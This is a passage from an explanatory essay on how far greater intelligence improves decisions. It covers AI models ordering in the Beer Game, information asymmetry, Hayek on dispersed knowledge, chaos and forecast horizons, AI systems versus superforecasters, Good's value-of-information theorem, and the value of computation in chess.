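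Newer, more knowledgeable models didn't always place better orders either. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did at least as well as DeepSeek-V3 on every category of business and finance question, yet it spent nearly twice as much in the Beer Game. The figure 46,700 appears seven times in the full results, under three different models, which suggests that they often ordered in the same poor pattern. GLM-5.2 did well with the right method, so not all recent models have this problem.

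### When better information does harm

Free information can't make a person who decides alone worse off on average if she uses it correctly, because she can always ignore it. But it can make her worse off when other people respond to what she knows.

Suppose the farmer offers to sell a used pump for 50. Half of such pumps are good and half are bad. A good one is worth 80 to her and 100 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing to her and 20 to the buyer. If neither knows which kind it is, the pump is worth an average of 40 to her and 60 to the buyer, so they trade and each gains 10 on average.

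Now suppose the buyer knows she has tested the pump but can't see the result. She would keep a good pump, since it is worth 80 to her, and sell a bad one. The buyer realises that any pump she offers for 50 must be bad and refuses to buy it, so neither of them gains anything.

| | Farmer's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| She hasn't tested the pump | 10 | 10 |
| She has tested it, and the buyer knows | 0 | 0 |
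| She has tested it in secret | 25 | −15 |

She can't fix this by promising to ignore the test. If the pump is good, selling it for 50 would cost her 30, so the buyer has no reason to believe her. The website Game Theory 101 gives the general principle that ignorance can make a cooperative move credible. Before the test, the buyer could trust her offer because she couldn't hold back the good pumps.

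The harm comes from the buyer knowing that the seller has a test result he can't check, not from the information itself. If she tests the pump in secret, she gains more than before, at his expense. If she can prove the result to him, they can agree on a price of 90 for a good pump or 10 for a bad one, and each gains 10 again.

Greater intelligence can have the same effect as the test. If the buyer knew that the farmer was much better at judging pumps, he would refuse for the same reason. When other people are involved, the argument that a better-informed mind decides better therefore holds only if their response to its advantage does not harm it more than the advantage helps.

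### Knowledge scattered among many people

So far, each player has lacked a few facts that someone else had. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the same is true across a whole economy. As the economist Daron Acemoglu summarises it in a Project Syndicate column, Hayek's argument is that no central authority can adequately collect and process the scattered, incomplete information that people hold. For example, a shop owner knows which customers are about to move away, and a mechanic knows which machine is likely to fail.

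Hayek thought that prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers thousands of miles away use less of it without needing to know about the mine. Like the number of the farmer's fields on the new watering schedule, the price is a single figure that takes the place of many interactions. If Hayek is right, a society can make good decisions about millions of interrelated variables even though nobody in it tracks more than a few.

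Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that powerful AI can make explicit the local knowledge that people used to carry in their heads, and that it lets a central decision maker process far more of the information it receives. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, describes their model as a company whose headquarters no longer has to leave decisions to local entrepreneurs once it can obtain their knowledge.

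Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that firms will grow larger, industries will become more concentrated and local managers will have less freedom, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. But such evidence is about who makes the decisions, and firms can grow and centralise without deciding any better, for example because size gives them more power over prices.

Acemoglu is more doubtful about how much information a machine could collect. The Addis Fortune version of his column (2026) points out that Hayek meant knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Markets also create information as people adapt to change. A shop owner may not know what she would pay for a new freezer until she has to choose between two, so there is nothing to collect beforehand.

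The Beer Game gives some support to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, since passing one local fact, current customer demand, up the chain lowered costs for every model that received it. But it is a very favourable case, because the retailer's sales are a single number that a computer can record, and nobody in the chain has a reason to misreport them. The farmer with a bad pump has a reason to lie, so an AI system that asked every seller about their pumps would have to work out which were telling the truth.

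## How far outcomes can be predicted at all

Even if every seller told the truth and every relevant fact reached headquarters, an AI might still be unable to predict what would happen next. In some systems, a tiny error in the facts keeps growing until the forecast is useless.

### How small errors grow

A process can involve no chance and still be hard to predict. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part, and repeats this with each result. Starting from 0.2, the sequence runs 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then repeats. Starting from 0.201, it looks almost the same at first, but the gap doubles at every step. After eight steps the first sequence is at 0.2 and the second at 0.456. Predicting roughly where the sequence will be after 20 steps requires knowing the starting number to about seven decimal places.

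The defining feature of chaos is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which means that a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz encountered this in 1961, when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout. He typed 0.506 where the machine had stored 0.506127, and before long the simulated weather looked nothing like the first run. Two years later he published a chaotic system with only three variables. A person could hold all three in mind, know exactly how each affects the others, and still be unable to predict what the system will do in the distant future.

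If the error in a forecast starts at *E* and doubles every *d* days, it reaches *E* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days. Let *S* be the error someone would make by always predicting the long-run average. The prediction horizon, beyond which a forecast is no better than that average, is then

*d* × log₂(*S*/*E*).

Suppose that temperature errors double every two days and that predicting the average for the season is off by 4°C.

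| Error in today's measurements | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 6 days |
| 0.25°C | 8 days |
| 0.125°C | 10 days |
| 0.0005°C (1,000 times as precise as the first row) | 26 days |
| 0.0000005°C (a million times as precise) | 46 days |

Each halving of the measurement error adds two days to the forecast, however good the measurements already are. If halving the error means placing instruments half as far apart in all three dimensions, it takes eight times as many of them, and the 26-day forecast takes about a billion times as many as the six-day one.

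### Where weather forecasting stands

Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as individual thunderstorms, double much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones. Measuring finer details therefore extends the forecast by less and less. If halving the error adds two days, halving it again adds one, and each further halving adds half as much as the last, the total gain can never exceed four days.

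Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. For several decades the range of useful forecasts grew by roughly a day per decade, so a six-day forecast became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. AI models trained on past weather have now overtaken the older physics-based models on many measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into daily use in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. In the example above, cutting the error by 20% would extend the horizon by about 15 hours.

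A 2025 experiment by Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim suggests that the two-week limit on useful weather forecasts may be too low. They adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, until its forecasts matched the later weather as closely as possible. With those conditions, the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the adjustments required knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also made up for faults in GraphCast itself.

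Average weather can be predicted much further ahead than the weather on a particular day. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. Whether chaos matters to the farmer therefore depends on what she is deciding. She needs to know the weather on particular days to time her harvest, but only what the season will probably be like to choose a crop.

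### Whether chaos caps the value of intelligence

Neil Lawrence uses this growth of uncertainty to argue that intelligence has a ceiling. In a passage quoted by Sotala, Lawrence says that exact simulation becomes exponentially more complex the further ahead it runs, so any decision-maker has to simplify, and that the simplifications introduce their own errors, which accumulate. He concludes that the resulting limit on prediction "places a fundamental limit on our ability to make intelligent decisions".

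*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a 2023 essay from the research group AI Impacts, applies similar reasoning to a mind with as much memory and computing power as physics allows. Such a mind would still have to measure the world with physical instruments, and in a chaotic system any remaining error would eventually grow until its predictions were no longer accurate.

Both are right that the returns diminish steeply. In the table, a thousand times the precision makes the forecast only about four times longer. But a few extra days can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the decision. Suppose the farmer needs eight dry days in a row to bring in her harvest, and rain on any of them would ruin it. A six-day forecast is too short for her to decide whether to start, but an eight-day forecast is long enough. A 26-day forecast helps her more only if she can wait for a better week.

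Sotala's reply that people may be far from the limit applies more strongly to some forecasters than to others. Someone looking at the sky can forecast the weather perhaps a day or two ahead, well short of the two-week limit, but a national weather service with satellites and supercomputers has much less room to improve. Lawrence himself expects machines to level off far above human intelligence, so he and Sotala disagree less about whether there is room for improvement than about how dramatic the results will be.

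### Steering takes less foresight than predicting

To control something, an agent needs some idea of what its actions will do, but it often doesn't need to predict far ahead because it can keep adjusting its actions.

A farmer can keep a tank's water level close to its target by forecasting only one day ahead, even if any deviation doubles every day. Each morning she measures the deviation to within 0.1 centimetres and adjusts the level by that amount. At most 0.1 centimetres of deviation remains, which grows to at most 0.2 by the next morning, so the level stays within 0.2 centimetres of the target as long as she corrects it daily. If she made only one correction, the remaining 0.1 could grow to more than a metre in ten days.

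Delay badly weakens this method. If her readings arrive five days late, an error of 0.1 centimetres has grown to 3.2, and the level can be off by 6.4 centimetres the next morning, 32 times more than without the delay. The Beer Game is hard for the same reason, since an order placed today has no effect for weeks. Steering also requires corrections strong enough to matter and a chance to make them. A government that adopts another country's currency, for example, can't adjust that decision daily.

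So Lawrence's limit applies most directly to one-time, irreversible decisions whose results take a long time to appear. In other decisions, a more capable agent may gain less from predicting further ahead than from noticing errors sooner and responding to them better.

### Which experts can predict

Outside the weather, nobody knows the doubling time of errors or where the horizon lies. Psychologists have approached the question indirectly, by finding out which experts perform well. James Shanteau's 1992 comparison, which Sotala reproduces, sorts 24 professions into two groups. These are some of them:

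| Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Clinical psychologists |
| Livestock judges | Student admissions staff |
| Soil judges | Parole officers |
| Chess masters | Personnel selectors |
| Accountants | Stockbrokers |
| Test pilots | Intelligence analysts |

Weather forecasters do well although the atmosphere is chaotic, partly because they seldom have to forecast further ahead than the weather can be predicted. They also get repeated practice and quick feedback, and they have formal tools for working out why a forecast succeeded or failed. In most of the professions that do poorly, practitioners have to judge how people will behave, and they often never find out what would have happened if they had decided differently.

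An outcome can be predictable even when experts predict it poorly. In Dawes's comparisons, a formula that weighted every variable equally predicted students' grades far better than the judges did, so the judges' predictions were much less accurate than they could have been.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust intuition, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The cues the expert can observe must be reliably related to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They thought that medicine and firefighting meet the first condition fairly well, but that the future prices of individual stocks and long-range political events hardly meet it at all. A 2014 meta-analysis that Sotala cites fits their view, since it found that practice improved performance more when the activity was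 more predictable.

Kahneman and Klein cite a long study by Philip Tetlock, which found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. They attribute this to the difficulty of the subject rather than to any failing in the experts. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been conceived as a girl. If differences that small can change the course of history, long-range political forecasts face the same obstacle as long-range weather forecasts.

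Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project asked people to forecast events months away, and some clearly did better than others. Researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. On the version they used, always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. In the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. The superforecasters also outdid professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified material, which suggests that most people weren't held back by a lack of secret information.

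Superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did 100 days ahead, so the other participants' errors at 100 days couldn't all have come from the events being unpredictable. This comparison doesn't show how much the superforecasters' accuracy could be improved on, which AI systems have begun to test.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

The fairest comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that gives the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI bots. It combines the professionals' answers into one forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. In the latest results, published on 1 December, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to distinguish from a tie (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

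For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability the bots gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. The last column converts each average score into a typical shortfall in probability.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
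| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons and in neither of the last two. Individually, the best professionals are still slightly ahead of the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the ten best.

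*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in August in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds these systems, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks judgment matters less than he had supposed, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take them too long. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

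The other main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes. The institute converts Brier scores to an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier), using a version of the Brier score on which saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the standings for autumn 2026:

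| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always certain and always right | 100 | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| 50% on everything | 50 | 0.25 |

This looks like a tie too, but the comparison is less direct because the superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty but says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is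 sound.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) also examines whether the AI systems are forecasting at all. About half the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and participants see the current price, which reflects what other people expect. Dominus calculated that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.93 on these questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. The institute's own basic language models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it.

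The leading system, from the company Cassi, scored 76.6 on the market questions, and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Copying the market price can't explain either score. But with so many entries, a few would beat the price by luck, and after correcting for this, Dominus found no entry that clearly beat it.

People's forecasts can also be more accurate than market prices. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), superforecasters had a better Brier score on the day before the election (0.086) than the prediction market Polymarket (0.101). These figures cover only 16 races and assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, though a Republican win there would have widened the gap.

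### How much room is left above people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly those working in teams with simple software. They think such events have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no forecaster could avoid, and that people are already close to that minimum (quoted in Scott Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026).

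If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected Brier score is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Better forecasting can shrink only the first term, because the second is noise. Suppose every event on ForecastBench had a true chance of either 89% or 11%. The second term would then be about 0.098, so superforecasters, who scored 0.097, would have no room to improve. If instead a well-informed forecaster could have known every answer in advance, better forecasting could eliminate the whole 0.097. We can't tell from the score alone which case is closer to the truth.

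The similar accuracy of human and AI forecasters is some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A common limit would explain why two such different kinds of forecaster do equally well, just as a limit might explain why 160 teams with different methods got such similar scores in the Fragile Families Challenge. But AI systems were trained on human writing, use the same news as human forecasters, and are often given human forecasts before making their own, so they could share people's mistakes as well as their limits.

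Their prediction has held up so far, because no AI system has shown a clear lead over a team of trained forecasters on the same questions. But it hasn't had a hard test yet. The bots only caught up in 2026, and two seasons of close results could mean either that there is a permanent ceiling or that the bots are in the middle of overtaking the humans. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

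*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes a weaker claim that fits the evidence better, that the room for improvement varies by task. Chess had a great deal, but noughts and crosses has none because any careful adult can avoid losing. Forecasting itself seems to be a mixture of tasks. In July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary ForecastBench leaderboard for questions from standard data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. Machines are well suited to looking up records and calculating how often something has happened before. AI has shown no comparable lead on one-off political events.

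Both people and machines evidently have room to improve at forecasting AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such error could be bad luck, but chance alone would produce errors in both directions, so repeated underestimates suggest that there is something forecasters could learn.

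An AI that is no more accurate than a superforecaster can still have a large practical advantage because it is faster and cheaper. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040, and got an answer of 7% in five minutes. Another AI system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so most people making decisions have never consulted one. With AI, they could now get forecasts of that quality for hundreds of small decisions. This assumes that accuracy on next month's elections carries over to questions about 2040, which nobody has been able to check.

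### Forecasting the effects of a choice

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but someone making a decision needs to know what will happen if they do one thing or another. About a year before Alexander's November essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and weren't willing to guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person.

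Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because probabilities alone don't show what causes what. If farmers switch to a new watering schedule mainly when they expect a drought, harvests will tend to be poor in years when they use it, even if the schedule always helps. A farmer who avoided the schedule because an accurate forecast linked it to poor harvests would make her harvest worse.

Alexander describes a possible remedy in which a forecaster estimates the outcome separately for every combination of background conditions, such as a dry spring or a high price for seed, and then compares cases that differ only in the choice made. Ten on-off conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people to estimate, but an AI system could do it. At least one company already does something like this, though no study has shown how well it works.

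Forecasts of a decision's effect are hard to check because nobody can rerun an election, for example, with one thing changed. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on as many times as they like, then compare an AI system's forecast of the decision's effect with the actual effect.

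## What further deliberation adds when the criteria are fixed

An AI system that forecasts a decision's effects in five minutes could also keep working for an hour or a week. Whether the extra time improves the decision depends partly on how well the decision-maker can tell better options from worse ones. In the simplest case, the criterion is fixed and the decision-maker applies it correctly. The farmer, for instance, wants the highest average profit and judges her options by it without error.

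### Why free information can't hurt a lone decider

The theory of deliberation's value grew out of a theory about new information, although deliberation uses only information the decider already has. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information cannot lower the expected utility of someone who decides alone and uses the information correctly. Ramsey had already sketched a version of the proof in the 1920s, in his note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990).

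The farmer is choosing between the thirsty crop (10 without a watering ban, 0 with one) and the hardy crop (6 either way). As before, the reservoir is low with probability 0.31, and there is a 90% chance of a ban if it is low and no chance otherwise. She can plant now, or walk over and look at the reservoir first.

| | Reservoir low (31%) | Reservoir not low (69%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty crop | 1 | 10 | 7.21 |
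| Hardy crop | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Look first, then plant the better crop | 6 | 10 | 8.76 |

Without looking, she should plant the thirsty crop and expect 7.21. Looking first raises this to 8.76, so the walk is worth 1.55.

For the general proof, call the possible results of looking *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, and let *U*(*a* | *e*) be the expected utility of option *a* once the decider knows the result *e*. The values of deciding now and of looking first are:

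- deciding now: max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) × *U*(*a* | *e*)
- looking first: Σ P(*e*) × max over *a* of *U*(*a* | *e*)

Someone who gets more information before deciding can still choose the option she would have chosen without it, so she can't do worse, and she does better on average if some possible result makes another option better. A weather report that would put the chance of a ban at either 20% or 35% wouldn't help the farmer, because she would plant the thirsty crop in both cases.

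*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the same thing for an agent that can use more or fewer of its past observations, and notes that this is a simple case of a broader theorem named after the statistician David Blackwell.

### What the proof assumes

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out several assumptions behind Good's theorem and gives cases in which they fail.

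- **Getting the information changes nothing else.** In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry. He is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check.
- **The decider will use the information well, and knows it.** A compulsive loser who reads the evidence correctly and then picks the worst option is better off not looking.
- **The information is free.** If the walk to the reservoir costs the farmer 2 in lost work, she should plant without looking.

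The theorem also depends on how the decider calculates expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Evidential decision theorists evaluate an act by what it would indicate about the world, so they take only the closed box. Suppose the predictor offers you a free look inside and is just as reliable about people who accept. After looking, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, which is evidence that the closed one is empty. Evidential decision theorists would therefore refuse to look. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds under causal decision theory, on which acts are evaluated by their effects.

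*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this independence of acts and states among the theorem's requirements and points out that the independence can fail in games. The farmer who tested her pump before trying to sell it lost out in a different way, because the buyer reacted to her having the result.

Decision-makers who lack definite probabilities are another exception. Suppose someone knows only a range for each probability and judges every plan by its worst case. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), free information can harm her if she can't commit to a plan that ignores it. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". But for the farmer at her reservoir, all the assumptions are reasonable.

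### Treating thought as information

Skyrms extends the theorem to someone who thinks further without learning new facts. Thinking may change her estimates, and on average she gains from this if her present probabilities equal the average of those she expects to end up with. If the farmer already expects thinking to make her more confident about the thirsty crop, she should be more confident now.

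Ulysses violated this condition on purpose. He expected the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, and he didn't regard that as learning, so he had himself tied to the mast to keep from acting on it. Someone who goes over a decision only to find reasons for what she already wants isn't learning either, but nothing stops her from acting on her conclusion.

Thinking also has to end. Suppose a good predictor has hidden money in whichever of two boxes she expects you not to choose. Whenever you lean towards one box, the other looks better, so you could go back and forth for ever. If you get nothing unless you choose, it may be best to pick a box immediately. Skyrms concludes that a decision-maker should evaluate a whole strategy for deliberating, including the chance that it never produces a decision.

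### When a calculation is worth its cost

Thinking takes time and energy, so the computer scientists Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in decision quality minus the loss from the time and energy it takes. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, this value includes the benefit of any later computations that it makes worthwhile, and a decider should stop and act when no computation has a positive value.

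Suppose the best option so far has an estimated value of α, and a computation will revise the estimate for a different option. If *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the new estimate, the expected benefit is

∫ (*x* − α) *p*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* greater than α.

Revising the estimated value of an alternative plan doesn't improve the decision if the new estimate is still below that of the current best plan, because the choice stays the same. For example, a farmer estimates that her best plan is worth 100 and another is worth 96. An hour of calculation will move the second estimate up or down by 10, with equal probability. If it rises to 106, she switches and gains 6. If it falls to 86, she keeps her original plan and gains nothing. The hour is therefore worth 3 on average, before accounting for the time spent. If the second estimate had started at 85, the hour would be worth nothing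 because the estimate could rise only to 95, even though she would learn just as much about the plan.

Russell and Wefald used this idea in a program for the board game Othello. It soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, while examining far fewer of them. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013, dating from about 1990) reports on an improved version. Against a standard program searching six moves deep, it won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions to the other's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show that it was the stronger player, but enough to show that it used much less computation.

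### Why the returns fall

A calculation is most valuable when two options are nearly tied. Suppose an hour's work will change the estimate for the farmer's second-best plan by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Second plan's estimate below the best by | Expected benefit of the hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.99 |
| 5 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.004 |

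As deliberation widens the gap between the options' estimated values, the benefit of continuing drops quickly. Each new calculation also tends to change the estimates less than the one before, because it is weighed together with all the earlier ones.

Suppose the farmer starts with two equally promising plans. The true difference between them has a standard deviation of 10, and each simulated season measures it with an error of 20.

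| Simulated seasons | Expected gain over picking at random | Average gain per added season |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.82 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 3.57 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 3.87 | 0.006 |
| No limit | 3.99 | |

If each simulated season takes 0.1 off her payoff and she has to fix the number in advance, she should run six. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that if she can decide as she goes, the expected number she should run is at most the value of perfect information divided by the amount each one takes off. Here that is 3.99/0.1, or about 40, because running more than that on average would take off more than perfect information could add.

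That limit applies only to the average. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. Whenever simulations of the second option have produced as many successes as failures, the decider knows no more than she did at the start, so another simulation is as useful as the first. If each simulation takes little enough effort, the best strategy therefore has no maximum length, although it is certain to stop eventually.

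### Why interactions keep the returns high for longer

If the variables don't interact, a decider soon runs out of useful things to think about. The NK model with ten components shows the contrast with variables that do interact. The table gives the average value of the best option a decider has found after examining a given number of options.

| Options examined | No interactions | Every component affects every other |
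|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 56 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 176 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Without interactions, she has the best option once she has tried changing each component, so examining the other 1,013 adds nothing. With interactions, she can still gain from examining more options until she has seen them all, but the gain per option shrinks. Examining the last 848 options adds only slightly more than examining the 120 before them.

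Interactions can also make someone stop deliberating too soon. Suppose the farmer's current plan is worth 100 and an alternative has an estimated value of 80. Two uncertainties about the alternative could each move that estimate up or down by 15, with equal probability. Resolving only one can't change her choice, since the estimate would reach 95 at most. But a quarter of the time both turn out well and the alternative is worth 110, so resolving both has an expected benefit of 2.5.

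A decider who judges each calculation as if it were her last would never begin deliberating. Russell and Wefald used this single-step assumption in their formula, though they showed that it doesn't hold in general. Hay and colleagues explain that it tends to end deliberation too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. For example, changing the seed or the watering schedule looks bad to the farmer until she works out what the two changes do together. A decider who can plan several calculations ahead has an advantage with such variables, even if she resolves them one at a time.

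### Chess players and their clocks

Chess is a good place to study how people use thinking time because its rules fix the criterion and computers can evaluate most moves far better than people can. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million online games. For each position, they compared the move the chess program Stockfish chose after a very shallow search with the one it chose after a deep search, and measured how much better the second was. Players thought longer in positions where the deep search helped more, and this tendency was greater in stronger players.

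Part of a strong player's skill is therefore knowing when to think. Russek and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which both experts and novices tended to make better moves with more time. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, describes research on about 200 million online moves in which extra time improved play and masters sometimes gained more than less experienced players. Masters may gain more because they better judge the positions they reach when calculating ahead.

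Longer deliberation can improve decisions even when slower moves are worse on average, because players think longest about the hardest positions. In professional tournaments, faster moves were better on average, which Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* presents as evidence against long deliberation. But suppose a player spends five seconds on each easy position and gets 90% of them right. On hard positions, she would get 40% right in five seconds, but gets 60% right by spending a minute. The extra thinking helps her, although her slow moves are still worse on average than her fast ones.

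Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for chess positions with few pieces left, so researchers can identify every mistake in them with certainty. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) checked players' moves in such positions, drawn from several million recorded games. The difficulty of a position predicted mistakes better than the player's skill or the time available. More deliberation can help, but a hard decision can still carry a greater risk of error than an easy one.

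### Whether distraction beats deliberation

In 2006 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that too much conscious thought could worsen complicated choices. Participants read about four cars, then spent four minutes either thinking about them or solving anagrams. Those who deliberated chose the best car more often when each car had four attributes, but the distracted group did better when each had twelve. Dijksterhuis proposed that unconscious thought can weigh many attributes at once, while conscious thought is limited to a few.

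Other psychologists had trouble repeating this result. Acker, in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, ran a version with 98 Australian students and found no advantage for unconscious thought. His combined analysis of 17 experiments also gave little evidence for one. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for the conditions that produce the effect and reported more failures to replicate it.

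Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then combined a meta-analysis with a much larger experiment. They tested 399 people under the conditions that seemed most likely to show a benefit from distraction, and found none. In the meta-analysis, the positive findings came from small studies, which are more likely to produce large effects by chance. Nieuwenstein and colleagues concluded that there is no reliable evidence that a short distraction leads to better decisions than deliberation.

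This removes an objection to deliberating about many variables, but it doesn't show that deliberation adds much in such tasks. Participants had to work from memory, so four more minutes of thought couldn't recover an attribute they had forgotten. The attributes also didn't interact. The best car was the one with the most good features, so anyone who kept a rough count while reading already had a good idea of which car was best.

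A 1991 study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler is sometimes cited for the same lesson. Students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Those who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. Those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts (0.11).

Wilson and Schooler proposed that writing down reasons made students pay attention to qualities that are easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and give them more weight in their ratings. If so, giving reasons changed the standard the students applied rather than making them worse at applying the same one. The result is a reason to be wary of deliberation when people haven't settled what they want, but it provides little evidence about a farmer who knows that she wants profit.

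### How much chess programs gain from searching longer

Chess programs can deliberate far longer than people without tiring, and their makers measure the benefit in rating points. A player rated 70 points above an opponent can expect to score about 60% of the available points.

Returns fall as thinking time grows. In one set of tests, described in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, the program Komodo gained 107 Elo points when its time per move rose from half a second to one second, and 81 when it rose from two seconds to four. Today's engines are much stronger, and Blass writes in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a post on the computer chess forum TalkChess, that doubling an engine's speed once added about 70 points but now adds almost none for the top engines. These figures come from enthusiasts who used different programs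 and settings, so they show the trend better than the exact rate.

One reason for the decline is that the criterion has a ceiling. If the starting position is a draw, as most experts believe, a perfect player can only draw against another perfect player. As engines approach perfect play, they draw more of their games against each other, and extra search has fewer mistakes to correct. Much more search then makes little difference to the result, although it would still be decisive against a person.

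*Useful data*, a page of measurements for Stockfish, also shows that an engine's strength depends on which moves it analyzes. An engine normally works out one best line of play in full and spends as little time as it can on the others. When every search went to the same depth, making the engine work out its two best lines raised its rating by 46 points. A third line added 8 more, a fourth 6 and a fifth 4. But when Stockfish 15.1 had to work out five lines within a fixed time limit, its rating fell by about 235 points, because it spent so much of that time on moves it was unlikely to play.

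### Mathematics with a proof checker

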